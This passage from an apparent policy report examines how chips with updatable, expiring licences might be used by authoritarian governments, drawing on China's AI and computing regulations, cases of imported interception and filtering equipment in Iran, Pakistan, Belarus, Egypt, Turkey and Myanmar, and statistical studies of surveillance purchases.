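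Governed chips would be a poor replacement for China's current system of model filing and answer filtering, because chips work at too low a level to spot banned phrases easily. A rule that chips run only signed models would enforce model filing, and companies would continue to filter the answers.

### Keyword updates for phones

The closest Chinese parallel to a policy update is in the same standard's section on phones and other devices that run models locally. When a model runs in a company's data centre, the company can filter every answer. A model stored on a phone can answer without a connection, so the filter has to be on the phone.

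Under the standard, the company activates the service through an official channel when the customer first uses it. A security module on the device checks the model's output against a keyword library and keeps safety logs. Whenever the device goes online, the company should send it new security policies. The company should also update the keywords regularly. The device must be able to upload its logs or let someone export them.

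Such services are already on the market. The CAC's latest notice includes three that run on phones, and *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, lists seven more from a July announcement.

When AI moved onto devices that cloud filters could not reach, Chinese regulators asked for a filter that companies could change after sale. This is probably the best evidence that they would find a use for updatable rules in data-centre chips. However, they asked for the filter in ordinary software, as Petrie and colleagues would predict of a government without governed chips.

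The phone filter is also much weaker than a FlexHEG device would be. The company, rather than a ministry, sends the updates, and the standard sets no deadline after which an outdated phone must stop working. Someone who ignores a major model update gets reminders. A phone that stays offline keeps its old keywords, and an open-weight model that someone installs on a laptop has no keyword library.

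### The exemption for research and internal use

The 2023 rules do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A university or firm can train or download a model and let its researchers or staff use it without filing anything or getting a regulator's approval. These organizations remain subject to other laws, including a general ban on using networks to incite subversion.

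The exemption that covers universities' internal models is the largest gap in the model rules that a chip rule could close, and Beijing left it open on purpose. The rules provide for "tolerant and cautious" supervision and encourage research. If officials wanted to approve these models, they could start by removing the exemption, a change that would be easy to draft. They have not done so, which suggests that they have not wanted that power enough to accept slower research.

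The cost of inspection may also have been a reason China exempted internal use from its 2023 rules. Without the exemption, someone would have to check what thousands of laboratories and companies run on their own machines. Governed chips would make those checks much cheaper, so the government might not grant the exemption again if the chips were already in place. The text of the rules does not show which reason mattered more, but a new AI law could. According to Merits & Tree, China's planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one.

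### What cloud companies must do for the authorities

Companies that rent out computing power need a telecommunications licence, which gives the industry ministry power over them. They also have duties under the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amendments raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad.

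China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies for lawful national-security work and criminal investigations (full text in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The article that creates that second duty mentions no court order. The CAC coordinates enforcement, and the police and the telecommunications authorities enforce the law within their own fields.

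The law also requires real names for internet access, telephone service, domain names, and services "such as" publishing and messaging. The list doesn't mention renting AI chips, but its wording is broad enough to include it. Customers might still hide their identity by using a front company or someone else's name.

"Network operators" include the owners and managers of networks as well as companies that sell services. Anyone who runs a private cluster, such as a university, therefore has to help the police just as a cloud company does. In practice, though, officials have to know that the cluster exists and rely on its staff to tell them what it runs.

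The logs would be of limited help because they cover network status and security incidents, and don't have to record which model a customer trained. If a customer rents a whole machine and encrypts the data, the cloud company may know little beyond the name on the account and the size of the bill. Signed workload logs from governed chips would at least add a reliable figure for how much computing the customer had done.

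Under one article of the law, officials may use information they obtain through their cybersecurity duties only to safeguard cybersecurity. That could keep a local department from using a company's commercial secrets for other purposes. It would probably do little to protect a dissident, since the same law lists national security among its aims and forbids inciting subversion online.

### Two national platforms for computing power

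The Chinese government has recently learned much more about where the country's computing power is. In August 2025, the China Computing Platform, which the industry ministry oversees, received data from ten provinces. By September 2026, it was connected to all 31 mainland provinces, regions and municipalities (Lin, 2026, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*). It tracks the state of the country's computing power in real time, and its stated uses include policy-making and "industry supervision". It also runs a marketplace with more than 200 providers and over 10,000 registered business users.

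The National Data Administration, a separate agency, has its own platform for monitoring and scheduling computing power, which is still in trials. The platform covered 1.45 million petaflops of AI computing power in August 2026, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That equals roughly 1.45 million H100s, at about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) each.

The national total in June was equivalent to about 2.19 million H100s, according to Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). Dividing the platform's figure by this total suggests that the platform covered 66% of China's AI computing power. But the total had grown by 177% in a year. If it kept growing at that pace, it would have reached about 2.59 million by late August, which would lower the platform's share to 56%. Between a third and a little under half of the country's AI computing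 power was therefore outside the platform, assuming that both counts use the same definitions.

The published accounts of the platform mention totals, operating conditions, and supply and demand, but not data on individual customers or jobs, so there is no good reason to think that an official can use it to read a laboratory's work.

Scheduling could give officials more power than monitoring does. A scheduler sends each job to a data centre with room for it, and more than 20 scheduling organisations have joined the National Data Administration's platform. Lin reports that the industry ministry also plans to move its platform towards unified scheduling. If every customer had to go through such a system, officials would not need governed chips to put a laboratory they disliked at the back of the queue. Neither platform has been announced as mandatory, however, and a laboratory that can rent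 directly from a provider can avoid the queue.

**Private clusters.** The *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for linking computing resources, aims to connect the "public" computing power of leading companies by 2026 and most of the country's by 2028. This goal does not cover clusters that a company keeps for its own work, but the government has other ways to learn about them, at least when they are large.

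The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025) describes the city's part in a national census of computing facilities. Telecommunications, data-centre and cloud companies had to report on facilities that were finished, under construction or planned as of 31 March 2025, including how many chips each facility had and what share were Chinese.

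An earlier notice from the same commission, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), required companies to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. The threshold is therefore 250 kilowatts, enough to power about 360 H100s, or fewer counting the rest of each server. The 512 accelerators in the earlier university example would draw about 358 kilowatts on their own, so the cluster would exceed the threshold. A server with eight accelerators would be far below it. The notice is addressed to companies, though, so a real university might not have to register.

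Energy inspectors visit the larger sites. The commission's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) includes computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks in that year's inspections. At the same rack size, 800 racks would total two megawatts, enough for almost 2,900 H100s. The inspectors check energy efficiency, but a company could hardly hide a cluster of that size from them.

Shanghai also subsidizes AI developers that rent computing power, offering them vouchers under *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a call for subsidy applications. Developers can apply themselves or let their provider apply through the city's scheduling platform. This attracts business to the platform without forcing anyone to use it.

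The stated reasons are industrial, and none of these documents mentions dissent or political loyalty. Officials complain of scattered data centres, poor records and idle machines, and they want small businesses to have easier access to computing power. Those reasons are believable because China is short of advanced chips.

The records could still be useful for political purposes later. For large commercial sites, the census has collected some of the information a chip registry would need, although a count of chips does not identify each device.

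### Approval of chip purchases

Beijing can also influence which chips enter China's data centres. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to report their plans to buy NVIDIA's RTX PRO 5500. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* attributes the news of this request to two people familiar with the matter. ChinaTechNews' *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the ministry told some companies it intended to approve the purchases.

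Reuters could not verify the story. But NVIDIA's spokesperson, asked about it, complained of both American export controls and "China's own limits on US imports". The second complaint supports the view that Beijing restricts purchases.

This control covers large companies that buy openly, but not buyers who use smugglers. The Reuters review of procurement documents suggests plenty of demand for restricted chips, including from universities. Once ByteDance has its chips, the ministry can refuse to approve the next order but cannot use the approval to stop machines already installed. A chip licence would let the ministry stop them at any time while the chips were in use.

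NVIDIA builds the RTX PRO 5500 for high-end professional computers. If Chinese companies fill data centres with such chips, a chip rule that covers only data-centre accelerators will miss them.

The ministry's reasons again look mainly industrial, as it has to balance a shortage of computing power against its wish to help Chinese chipmakers. The 2023 AI rules "encourage" the use of safe and reliable chips, and the census question about Chinese-made chips lets officials see who has followed that advice. Approving purchases one company at a time would allow officials to favour firms that please them politically, but nothing in the reports suggests that they chose ByteDance or Alibaba for that reason.

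American policy is now pushing the same companies towards Chinese chips faster than encouragement did. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026), the three companies are moving part of their 2027 NVIDIA budgets to domestic suppliers. Tencent may move as much as half. More of China's computing would then run on chips whose makers have to obey Beijing. Those chips may be scarce, though, because TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers, according to the same report.

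If the government wanted a chip rule, it might not need a new law. The Cybersecurity Law lets companies sell "key network equipment" only after it passes certification or testing against compulsory standards, and regulators decide which products are in the catalogue of such equipment. They could make signed policy updates a condition of sale by adding accelerators to the catalogue and writing a standard that requires the updates.

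### Action against people and companies

The best public figures on enforcement come from a CAC campaign against abuses in AI applications. Merits & Tree reports that in the campaign's first phase, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal content.

Only about 2,200 services and applications had filed or registered by the end of October. Unless the two counts define a product differently, most of the 14,000 must have been operating without filing or registering. This shows that many products escape the filing system and that regulators can find them by ordinary means. A rule that let chips run only filed models would have stopped some of these products before they reached the public, but not those that used a filed model for a forbidden purpose.

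The totals do not separate criticism of the government from fraud, pornography or faked images, and "dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to removal. Treating all 14,000 as cases of political repression would therefore be wrong.

Every filed service is nevertheless designed to censor political content, because the rules and the standard explicitly list what political content is forbidden. This censorship affects everyone who uses these services, whether or not officials are interested in them. The duty to report users threatens individuals more directly. A dissident who asks a public chatbot for help with a banned leaflet could lose the account and come to the attention of the police.

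There seems to be no public case of Chinese officials using the computing platforms or chip approvals to punish a critic, a university or a firm for political reasons. The platforms are new, so this is weak evidence about how officials will use them. Officials can also pressure large companies in other ways, as they did in the campaign against technology firms from 2020 to 2022.

### Which gaps a chip rule could close

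The table takes the gaps in turn and assumes that a Chinese authority holds the signing keys.

| What escapes now | What a chip rule could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiled models on a firm's or university's own cluster | Run only models with a regulator's signature | Research needs unsigned models |
| Small servers that nobody has registered | Let their chip licences expire | The chips must have had the control when sold, or accept it in an update |
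| Undeclared jobs on rented machines | Record how much computing each customer used | The record does not show the subject |
| Smuggled, older or workstation chips | Very little | Most would not check for the regulator's signature |
| Computing power rented abroad | Very little | The chips answer to someone else |
| Foreign chatbots reached through a VPN | Nothing | The model runs in another country |

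The first gap is the most important, and it would be harder to close than it looks. Training changes a model's parameters at every step, so a regulator cannot sign the finished model in advance. A rule that let chips run only signed models would stop all training unless it included exceptions.

The regulator could exempt approved laboratories. That would give it considerable power over universities, because a laboratory that lost its approval could no longer train any models. The regulator could instead exempt small clusters, much as FlexHEG's minimal rule set would.

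Updates would add to the regulator's work. If each of the 1,245 filed services changed its model once a month, the regulator would have to sign about 15,000 models a year. It could let companies sign their own updates, since the national standard already calls for them to repeat their safety assessment after an important change. But the regulator would then be trusting the companies, as it does now.

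Beijing could narrow this gap without chip rules by ending the exemption and making universities and firms file the models they use internally. Most would probably comply, because they have a lot to lose. The chip rule would add control over the few that did not, and officials would not need inspections to find them. It would also let a ministry slow or stop a private cluster without asking the staff who run it, which existing controls on models, cloud services and purchases do not allow.

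Renting computing power abroad has been a much larger escape route for Chinese companies, and a Chinese chip rule would barely affect it. The accelerators are mostly NVIDIA's, in data centres in South-East Asia, and would not accept a signature from Beijing. The new American restrictions are closing this route. According to the Reuters report, they have already delayed a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and Moonshot AI has warned that its major releases could be more than a year apart instead of six months. Companies that switch to Chinese cloud providers will come under the existing cloud rules, so a chip rule would matter mainly for those that build their own clusters.

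## What happened when interception and filtering equipment reached authoritarian governments

China designed most of its controls on AI for its own use, but many other authoritarian states would import governed chips with controls that others had designed for safety or trade policy. Their record with imported telephone and internet equipment, much of which also came with built-in controls, is the closest thing to a test of what they would do.

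### Interception in Iran

Lawful interception is a built-in function of telecommunications networks that lets authorised officials copy a user's communications. It is the closest parallel to a governed chip, because democracies requested it for ordinary police work and manufacturers then included it as standard. Index on Censorship traced it to a US law, passed at the FBI's request, that made telephone networks and their suppliers build in a flexible wiretapping capability. European governments insisted on it too, and all modern mobile networks now have it, according to Nokia Siemens Networks' *Response to lawsuit filed by Isa and Mehdi Saharkhiz*.

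Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture of Finland's Nokia and Germany's Siemens, sold roughly a third of the deployed mobile and data capacity to two large Iranian operators, MCI and Irancell, one of its executives told a European Parliament committee, according to DW. Both operators received the interception function. MCI also received a monitoring centre, which officials use to look through what a network has intercepted.

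The stated purpose of the interception equipment in Iran was to comply with local law. Most countries, including Iran, require networks to be able to intercept communications. Nokia Siemens Networks said in *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran* that the equipment was solely for monitoring local voice calls, and it denied supplying any internet filtering.

Nokia Siemens Networks later accepted that there were credible reports of Iran using telecommunications monitoring to suppress dissent. In its *Statement to the European Parliament Public Hearing on New Information Technologies*, the company called monitoring centres "problematic" and said it should have understood the issues in Iran better in advance. It told the Iranian Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi that it had stopped all work on monitoring centres there in 2009 and sold that part of its business the same year.

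The seller has confirmed the sale, but the evidence of political use is weaker. The seller called reports of such use credible but did not describe any particular call that officials had tapped. Isa Saharkhiz and his son Mehdi sued the seller in the United States, alleging brutal treatment by the Iranian government. The seller replied that they were blaming the wrong party.

Authoritarian governments did not have to modify the equipment to use it against dissidents. An interception system copies a call in the same way whether the speaker is a drug dealer or a newspaper editor, and "lawful" interception means lawful in the country where the network operates. Similarly, if Iranian law banned a kind of research, a chip licence that enforced Iranian law would block that research.

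### The same business in Pakistan

After its sale, the monitoring-centre business continued as Trovicor and then as Datafusion, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, according to Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025). Datafusion has sold monitoring centres to Pakistani telecommunications companies, along with interception software from the German company Utimaco. Amnesty found shipments in trade records from 2014 to 2024.

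Pakistan's telecommunications regulator requires operators to install this equipment, known as the Lawful Intercept Management System. When an official enters a phone number, the system can intercept calls and texts, locate the phone, and show which websites its user visits. It can monitor more than four million people at a time, about 2% of the population.

Pakistani law requires a warrant, but according to Amnesty International, court records show that nobody ever obtained one for information held in the system, and since 2024 intelligence officers above a certain rank have had unlimited access without a warrant. Asia News Network's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* reports that details of the system emerged in a case that Bushra Bibi, wife of former prime minister Imran Khan, brought in the Islamabad High Court.

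The court records are unusually good evidence that a legal safeguard failed, but the evidence about individual targets is weaker. A journalist quoted in Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) published a story about corruption and said that officials then questioned people the journalist had spoken to, even on WhatsApp, about why they had been in contact. The account doesn't establish which system the officials used. The Pakistani government did not answer Amnesty's letters.

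Pakistan's system accepts a phone number without checking for a warrant, so the warrant requirement works only if officials choose to follow it. A governed chip could require signatures from several countries before accepting a new rule, and a Pakistani intelligence officer could not skip that step. But if the government held the only key, the chip could check whether the signature was genuine but not whether a judge had approved the order.

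In Pakistan, telecommunications insiders told Amnesty that they could not refuse the military's requests for information. If that is typical, critics of governed chips overestimate how much protection people lose when a chip carries out an order instead of an employee who might refuse. But a company's staff might resist harder if ordered to shut down its machines, which is a more visible act than handing over information.

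### Website blocking in Belarus

Deep packet inspection equipment identifies the type of internet traffic or reads its content, and can block, slow or copy it. Internet providers use it to keep busy networks running. Sandvine, a Canadian company owned at the time by the American private equity firm Francisco Partners, was a leading example of a supplier whose equipment was used for other purposes.

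In August 2020, Belarusians protested across the country over a disputed presidential election. Gallagher reported for Bloomberg that a state-run internet agency used Sandvine's products to block thousands of websites. The National Traffic Exchange Center, through which Belarus connects its networks, bought the products. Sandvine (2020) said it had licensed the technology so that the internet could operate "securely, openly and free of malware".

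Sandvine investigated and found that somebody had inserted "custom code" into its products to obstruct the flow of information during the election. It said this was a human rights violation and had automatically ended the customer's licence agreement. This is about the strongest evidence of misuse one could expect, because the seller confirmed it against its own commercial interest.

The explanation about custom code is less convincing because it implies that Belarus had to alter the product before it could censor anything. Whatever engineers did in Belarus, ordinary website blocking was already a standard feature of Sandvine's equipment, as researchers had shown two years earlier.

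Ending the licence agreement had little immediate effect. It meant that Sandvine would stop providing software updates and technical help, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belarus*. On 25 September, ten days after announcing its findings, the company was still demanding that Belarus return the equipment and "refrain from choking the internet", which suggests that it could not disable the equipment remotely.

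The Sandvine case is probably the best argument in the record for letting exporters keep control of governed chips. Sandvine knew about the abuse within weeks and wanted to stop it, but could not. With 90-day chip licences, it could have disabled all the equipment by the end of the year. But it learned of the abuse from the press during a political crisis watched around the world, and few cases of misuse would attract that much attention.

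### Spyware in Turkey and censorship in Egypt

The most detailed technical evidence comes from *Bad Traffic* (2018), an investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. It concerned PacketLogic, a Sandvine product that can block traffic and inject data into someone's internet connection.

When a customer hasn't paid the bill, an internet provider can use injection to answer a request for a website with a short message that redirects the browser to a page about the missing payment. In Turkey, somebody used the same form of redirect to deliver spyware. When targeted users tried to download a genuine program, such as Avast antivirus, the equipment redirected them to a copy that also contained spyware. There were hundreds of victims in Turkey and Syria, and at least one of the targeted addresses appeared to serve a Kurdish militia that Turkey was fighting.

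Citizen Lab found this by sending a request to download a web browser to every address in the internet's older addressing system. Dozens of addresses on the network of Türk Telekom, a large Turkish provider, replied with the malicious redirect. Every packet of internet data carries an identification number, which normally varies, but in these replies it was always 13330.

The researchers bought a second-hand PacketLogic device and tested it in a laboratory to find out what had produced the Turkish replies. They wrote a rule that redirected anyone requesting the Avast installer. The software had a button for inserting the redirect, so they only had to fill in the destination. The device's replies carried the number 13330 and matched the Turkish ones, except that the Turkish replies had a delay of a tenth of a second before the final packet. The researchers' firmware dated from 2009, and they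 suspected that a later version had added the delay.

In Egypt, devices with the same fingerprint blocked dozens of political, news and human rights websites, including those of Al Jazeera and Human Rights Watch. The researchers reproduced the blocking too, with a built-in action called "Reject". The devices also redirected people to advertisements and to pages that used their computers to mine cryptocurrency, apparently to make money for whoever was running the devices. During 32 minutes in January 2018, more than a third of the Egyptian addresses that answered a scan returned the advertising redirect.

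Sandvine called the findings "false, misleading, and wrong" and said PacketLogic could not inject any kind of payload. Citizen Lab replied that it had never claimed that the device carried the spyware itself. A redirect fits in one packet, and Sandvine's letter implied that users could inject one packet. The laboratory match is strong evidence of what equipment was used. The identity of the operators is inferred, but the inference is reasonable because the Turkish operation had earlier used FinFisher, spyware whose maker says it sells only to governments.

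Five years later, Citizen Lab (2023) told Sandvine that someone had used the same general method, on a link between Telecom Egypt and Vodafone Egypt, to target a person in Egypt with spyware. Citizen Lab attributed the injection to PacketLogic devices.

Turning a billing notice into an attack took only a new destination and a list of targets. This matters for governed chips because a change about as small crippled training in the university example. The Egyptian advertising scheme also shows that political control is not the only temptation. An official with the power to slow a company's chips might use it to collect bribes.

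### The seller's safeguards

Sandvine had safeguards on paper. Its terms of use prohibited malicious injection, and customers needed separate software licences for components that could be used to violate human rights. A Business Ethics Committee had to approve sales to countries with poor governance scores, and the customer had to sign a certificate promising not to misuse the equipment.

Under that policy, sales to Egypt and Turkey should have needed the committee's approval. In the World Bank's governance indicators for 2016, Egypt ranked in the 14th percentile and Turkey in the 30th for "voice and accountability", which includes freedom of expression. Sandvine would not discuss either country, citing confidentiality. Either the committee approved the sales or the policy did not apply to them, perhaps because they came before it.

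The second-hand device had a licence that appeared to be permanent but did not cover upgrades. The company could therefore refuse to sell new features, but could not withdraw old ones. The chip licences that RAND and others propose would expire, which is a real improvement. But people like those on Sandvine's committee would still decide whether to renew them, and would still lose sales if they refused.

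In February 2024, the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its Entity List, which effectively barred the company from obtaining American technology. According to the official notice, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *US blacklists Sandvine for censorship, web monitoring in Egypt*, Sandvine's products had enabled Egypt to block news and target "political actors and human rights activists".

The listing quickly led Sandvine to change. By October, the company had replaced its leadership, left 32 non-democratic countries and begun leaving another 24, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). The Commerce Department then removed it from the list after only eight months. The digital rights group Access Now worried in *Proceed with caution* that this could set a precedent for removing companies too early.

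The listing came late for people in Egypt, nearly six years after Citizen Lab published its first report. The department's announcement does not mention disabling equipment already in use. Being able to disable installed machines would not have helped until the US government decided to act, and that decision took far longer than the investigation.

### When the supplier leaves

Pakistan kept using its supplier's internet filtering hardware after the supplier left. Amnesty International found that the country installed a national filter in 2018 with Sandvine's technology and replaced it in 2023 with a more advanced one from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. The early version of the new filter ran partly on Sandvine's old hardware. The new system also reused equipment from the American company Niagara Networks that copies traffic from fibre-optic cables.

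Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) attributes Sandvine's departure from Pakistan to US sanctions pressure, but the US listed Sandvine only in 2024, after Geedge had started work. Whatever the cause, Pakistan ended up with a stronger filter after losing its Western supplier.

A chip that stopped working without a licence would be harder to reuse than a Sandvine server, which is a general-purpose machine that can run other software. Its supplier would also be harder to replace, as long as few companies can make leading accelerators. Chip exporters would therefore probably have more leverage over buyers than Sandvine had, at least until Chinese chipmakers produce enough to export.

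### The Geedge leak

Geedge's founders include Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship. More than 100,000 of the company's internal documents leaked, and journalists and human rights groups spent almost a year examining them before publishing their findings in September 2025. According to InterSecLab, one of the groups involved, the documents show contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one unidentified country. *Exporting the Great Firewall*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes earlier evidence that China was exporting its censorship model as circumstantial or uncertain.

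Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is a filter for internet providers. Geedge describes itself as a network security supplier, and the gateway does have security functions, but it can also find and block VPNs, cut off internet access to regions, infect users with malware and locate individuals. Global Voices reported that Geedge helped Myanmar's military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. The equipment there can monitor up to 81 million connections at once, which represents fewer than 81 million people because a single phone may have dozens of connections open.

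In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where Geedge tested newer features, the software could map a person's relationships from their contacts and online groups. It could also send an alert when a targeted person entered a certain area or changed SIM cards.

Geedge's arrangement with its customers resembles one that an importer of governed chips might negotiate. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes a program that local officials use to decide which VPNs to block or allow. Geedge controls the underlying inspection system and updates it remotely from China, giving foreign customers new features, some of them developed on Chinese users. The company also pools the addresses of VPN servers found in every country, so a server identified in Pakistan can soon be on a block list in Myanmar.

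The customer therefore writes the rules, and the exporter maintains the equipment that enforces them. A supplier of Chinese AI chips could offer the same arrangement, in which the local ministry signs the limits on who may use the chips and the manufacturer signs the firmware. This is only a possibility, since nothing in the leak concerns AI chips.

The leak also describes something close to an expiring chip licence. Geedge used Sentinel, a product from a subsidiary of the French company Thales, to put a time limit on customers' access to its software. Amnesty's researchers say that Geedge's machines will not run without Sentinel. Thales confirmed that Geedge was a customer but insisted that the software did not depend on its product, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (2025).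 Either way, the time limit was meant to make sure that governments paid, which suggests that exporters will use an off-switch to serve their own priorities.

The evidence about what Geedge Networks' firewall can do is now very strong. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of the firewall from the leaked code and ran it. They learned how it stores its blocking rules and found quirks that let them recognise similar equipment inside the Great Firewall.

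The evidence of what officials did to particular people is much weaker. Tong and Cai found no direct evidence that Myanmar's government had used Geedge's technology to target individual activists, journalists or dissidents, though the technology made this possible. The leak also contains little about prices and contract terms, and no explicit orders from the Chinese state.

### Equipment built for repression and equipment repurposed for it

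Cases where controls were introduced for some reason other than censorship are better evidence about governed chips. A government that buys a Geedge filter is already looking for a way to censor the internet, so its later censorship doesn't show whether a neutral control would have tempted it.

| Equipment | Purpose given | Political use | Repurposed? | Evidence of that use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
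| Nokia Siemens interception, Iran | Police investigations | Monitoring dissent | Yes, by choice of target | Moderate; the seller accepted the reports as credible |
| Datafusion and Utimaco interception, Pakistan | Police and security work under warrant | Monitoring without warrants | Yes, by ignoring the law | Strong on warrants, weaker on individual targets |
| Sandvine, Belarus | Security and blocking malware | Blocking sites during protests | Yes | Strong; the seller confirmed it |
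| Sandvine, Egypt and Turkey | Traffic management and "regulatory compliance" | Blocking news; delivering spyware | Partly | Strong on the device, weaker on who ran it |
| Geedge, Myanmar and Pakistan | Network security | Blocking VPNs and apps | No, built for it | Strong on capability, weak on individual targets |

The case of Sandvine in Egypt and Turkey is hard to classify because the seller advertised its equipment for blocking websites but not for delivering spyware. In a brochure section titled "Regulatory Compliance – Traffic Blocking", Procera, as the maker of PacketLogic was then called, offered to block services for a whole network or a single subscriber, or slow them until they became unusable, and to send engineers to help. A Turkish newspaper reported in 2014 that the government was negotiating to buy a PacketLogic system for surveillance and censorship, and that the deal had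 caused alarm inside the company.

FlexHEG's designers are not advertising political control, so interception equipment is the fairer comparison. But a company selling governed chips to a ministry might well market them for "regulatory compliance", and the ministry might not distinguish much between safety regulations and political ones.

Purpose-built equipment also weakens the case that repurposing matters. Governments that want to filter the internet can buy a product made for it, so denying them dual-use equipment may only change the supplier. No comparable product is known for controlling other people's accelerators, and chips with updatable rules would fill that gap if they became common for reasons of safety or trade.

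### Who resists a built-in control

Researchers and foreign competitors resisted the Clipper chip, a US scheme for encryption that the government could unlock. Their resistance depended on an open society, where researchers could publish their findings and customers could buy other products.

Data-centre chips would meet some of the same resistance. Researchers abroad could examine them, as Citizen Lab did with its second-hand PacketLogic device, although Ablove and colleagues were lucky to have leaked source code to use. Customers would have fewer alternatives, and the opponents would be fewer and richer than the public that could reject Clipper. A large cloud company might quietly negotiate for an exemption that would not help a university with 512 accelerators.

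Encryption has given ordinary users a different kind of protection. When a Pakistani user visits an encrypted website, the interception system can show which site it was but not what the person read there. The spyware in Turkey reached people only because well-known software sites sent them to unencrypted downloads by default. This protection didn't require anyone in either country to defy an official, because website owners and browser makers, many of them abroad, had made encryption normal.

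Encryption would not protect owners of governed chips in the same way. It hides a message from the network that carries it, but an accelerator normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with them. And a rule that limits the chip's speed or stops it can be enforced without reading the data.

### How far the comparison goes

These five scandals are a biased sample, so they cannot show how often governments misuse the equipment they import. Reporters and human rights groups look for abuse, and interception equipment that police use only against criminals such as kidnappers goes unreported. The academic Ben Wagner pointed out in The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* that call-monitoring centres are common around the world, while public internet filtering is rare.

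In October 2024, Sandvine had left or was leaving 56 non-democratic countries, but public accounts of political misuse of its products name only a handful, chiefly Egypt, Turkey, Belarus, Pakistan and Russia. The difference gives a rough idea of how many cases could be missing from the public record. Perhaps most of the other buyers only managed their traffic, or perhaps nobody checked. The Turkish operation came to light partly because the equipment replied to requests from outside the country, and Citizen Lab noted that one extra condition in the rule would have prevented those replies.

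Misuse of chips would be harder still to detect. Researchers in Toronto could test Egypt's internet because it connects to everyone else's. They cannot send a test request to a private cluster to see whether a ministry has slowed it down. They would have to rely on the owner to complain or somebody to leak the records, so a lack of reported cases would be weaker evidence against misuse for chips than for networks.

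Whoever operates telecommunications equipment usually controls it. Iran could tap calls without authorization from Finland, and Belarus could keep using Sandvine's devices against the company's wishes. These cases are fairly strong evidence that some governments will misuse controls they can operate alone. They are much weaker evidence about chips whose keys stay abroad, because hardly any of this equipment depended on keys held in another country.

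The largest difference between network equipment and AI chips is what they handle. Networks carry almost everyone's calls, messages and reading, so whoever controls them can find a critic, listen in and cut the person off from others. Accelerators run computations for far fewer organisations. O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed chip controls could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, but Pakistani officials could not have used a chip rule to find out whom a journalist had been calling. The known victims of interception and filtering are people who wanted to speak or read. In none of these cases did a government use imported controls to stop a laboratory or a company from computing.

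## What statistical studies show about surveillance technology and repression

Economists and political scientists have used large sets of records, such as procurement contracts and lists of political prisoners, to study surveillance technology and repression. Most of their studies are about China, and all of them concern tools for watching people or controlling communication, not chips.

### Police purchases after unrest in China

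Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether Chinese police buy more facial recognition after protests. Among almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. To measure unrest, they used 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 listed in GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They compared purchases and unrest, quarter by quarter, across 344 prefectures, the level of government below the province.

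Purchases rose in the quarter after unrest. An increase of 18 events (one standard deviation, a measure of how much a number typically varies) was followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts (0.2 standard deviations). This is a modest response to a very large jump in unrest, since the average prefecture had only 2.4 events and 1.7 such contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it.

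But unrest and purchases might also rise together for some other reason. A booming city may have more land disputes and a richer police force. To deal with this, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. The method has four steps:

1. Collect 18 daily measures for each prefecture, such as rain, thunder, wind and visibility.
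2. Let a statistical procedure choose the combinations that best predict local unrest, including whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day.
3. Use those combinations to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have had because of its weather.
4. Test whether police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after the predicted unrest was high.

They did, and the estimate rose from 0.2 to about 0.38. This estimate is causal only if the weather affects purchases solely through unrest. A bad storm could also hurt the local economy and therefore the police budget, but controlling for local income and government revenue barely changed the result.

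The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimate depends on how the procedure randomly divides the data. The published estimate of 0.38 came from one random division, while the median over 100 divisions was 0.24. Weather alone also predicted unrest poorly and did not predict purchases at all, so the method relies on days when people were already protesting elsewhere in China.

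### Did the purchases reduce protest?

Beraja and colleagues looked at what happened when the weather favoured protest. If facial recognition works, such weather should produce less unrest in places where police already have a lot of the technology. They used weather because police who expect trouble buy more equipment, which would make a simple comparison between places misleading. The table gives their results for prefectures with one standard deviation more of each item.

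| What the prefecture already had more of | Effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by police | About 25% smaller |
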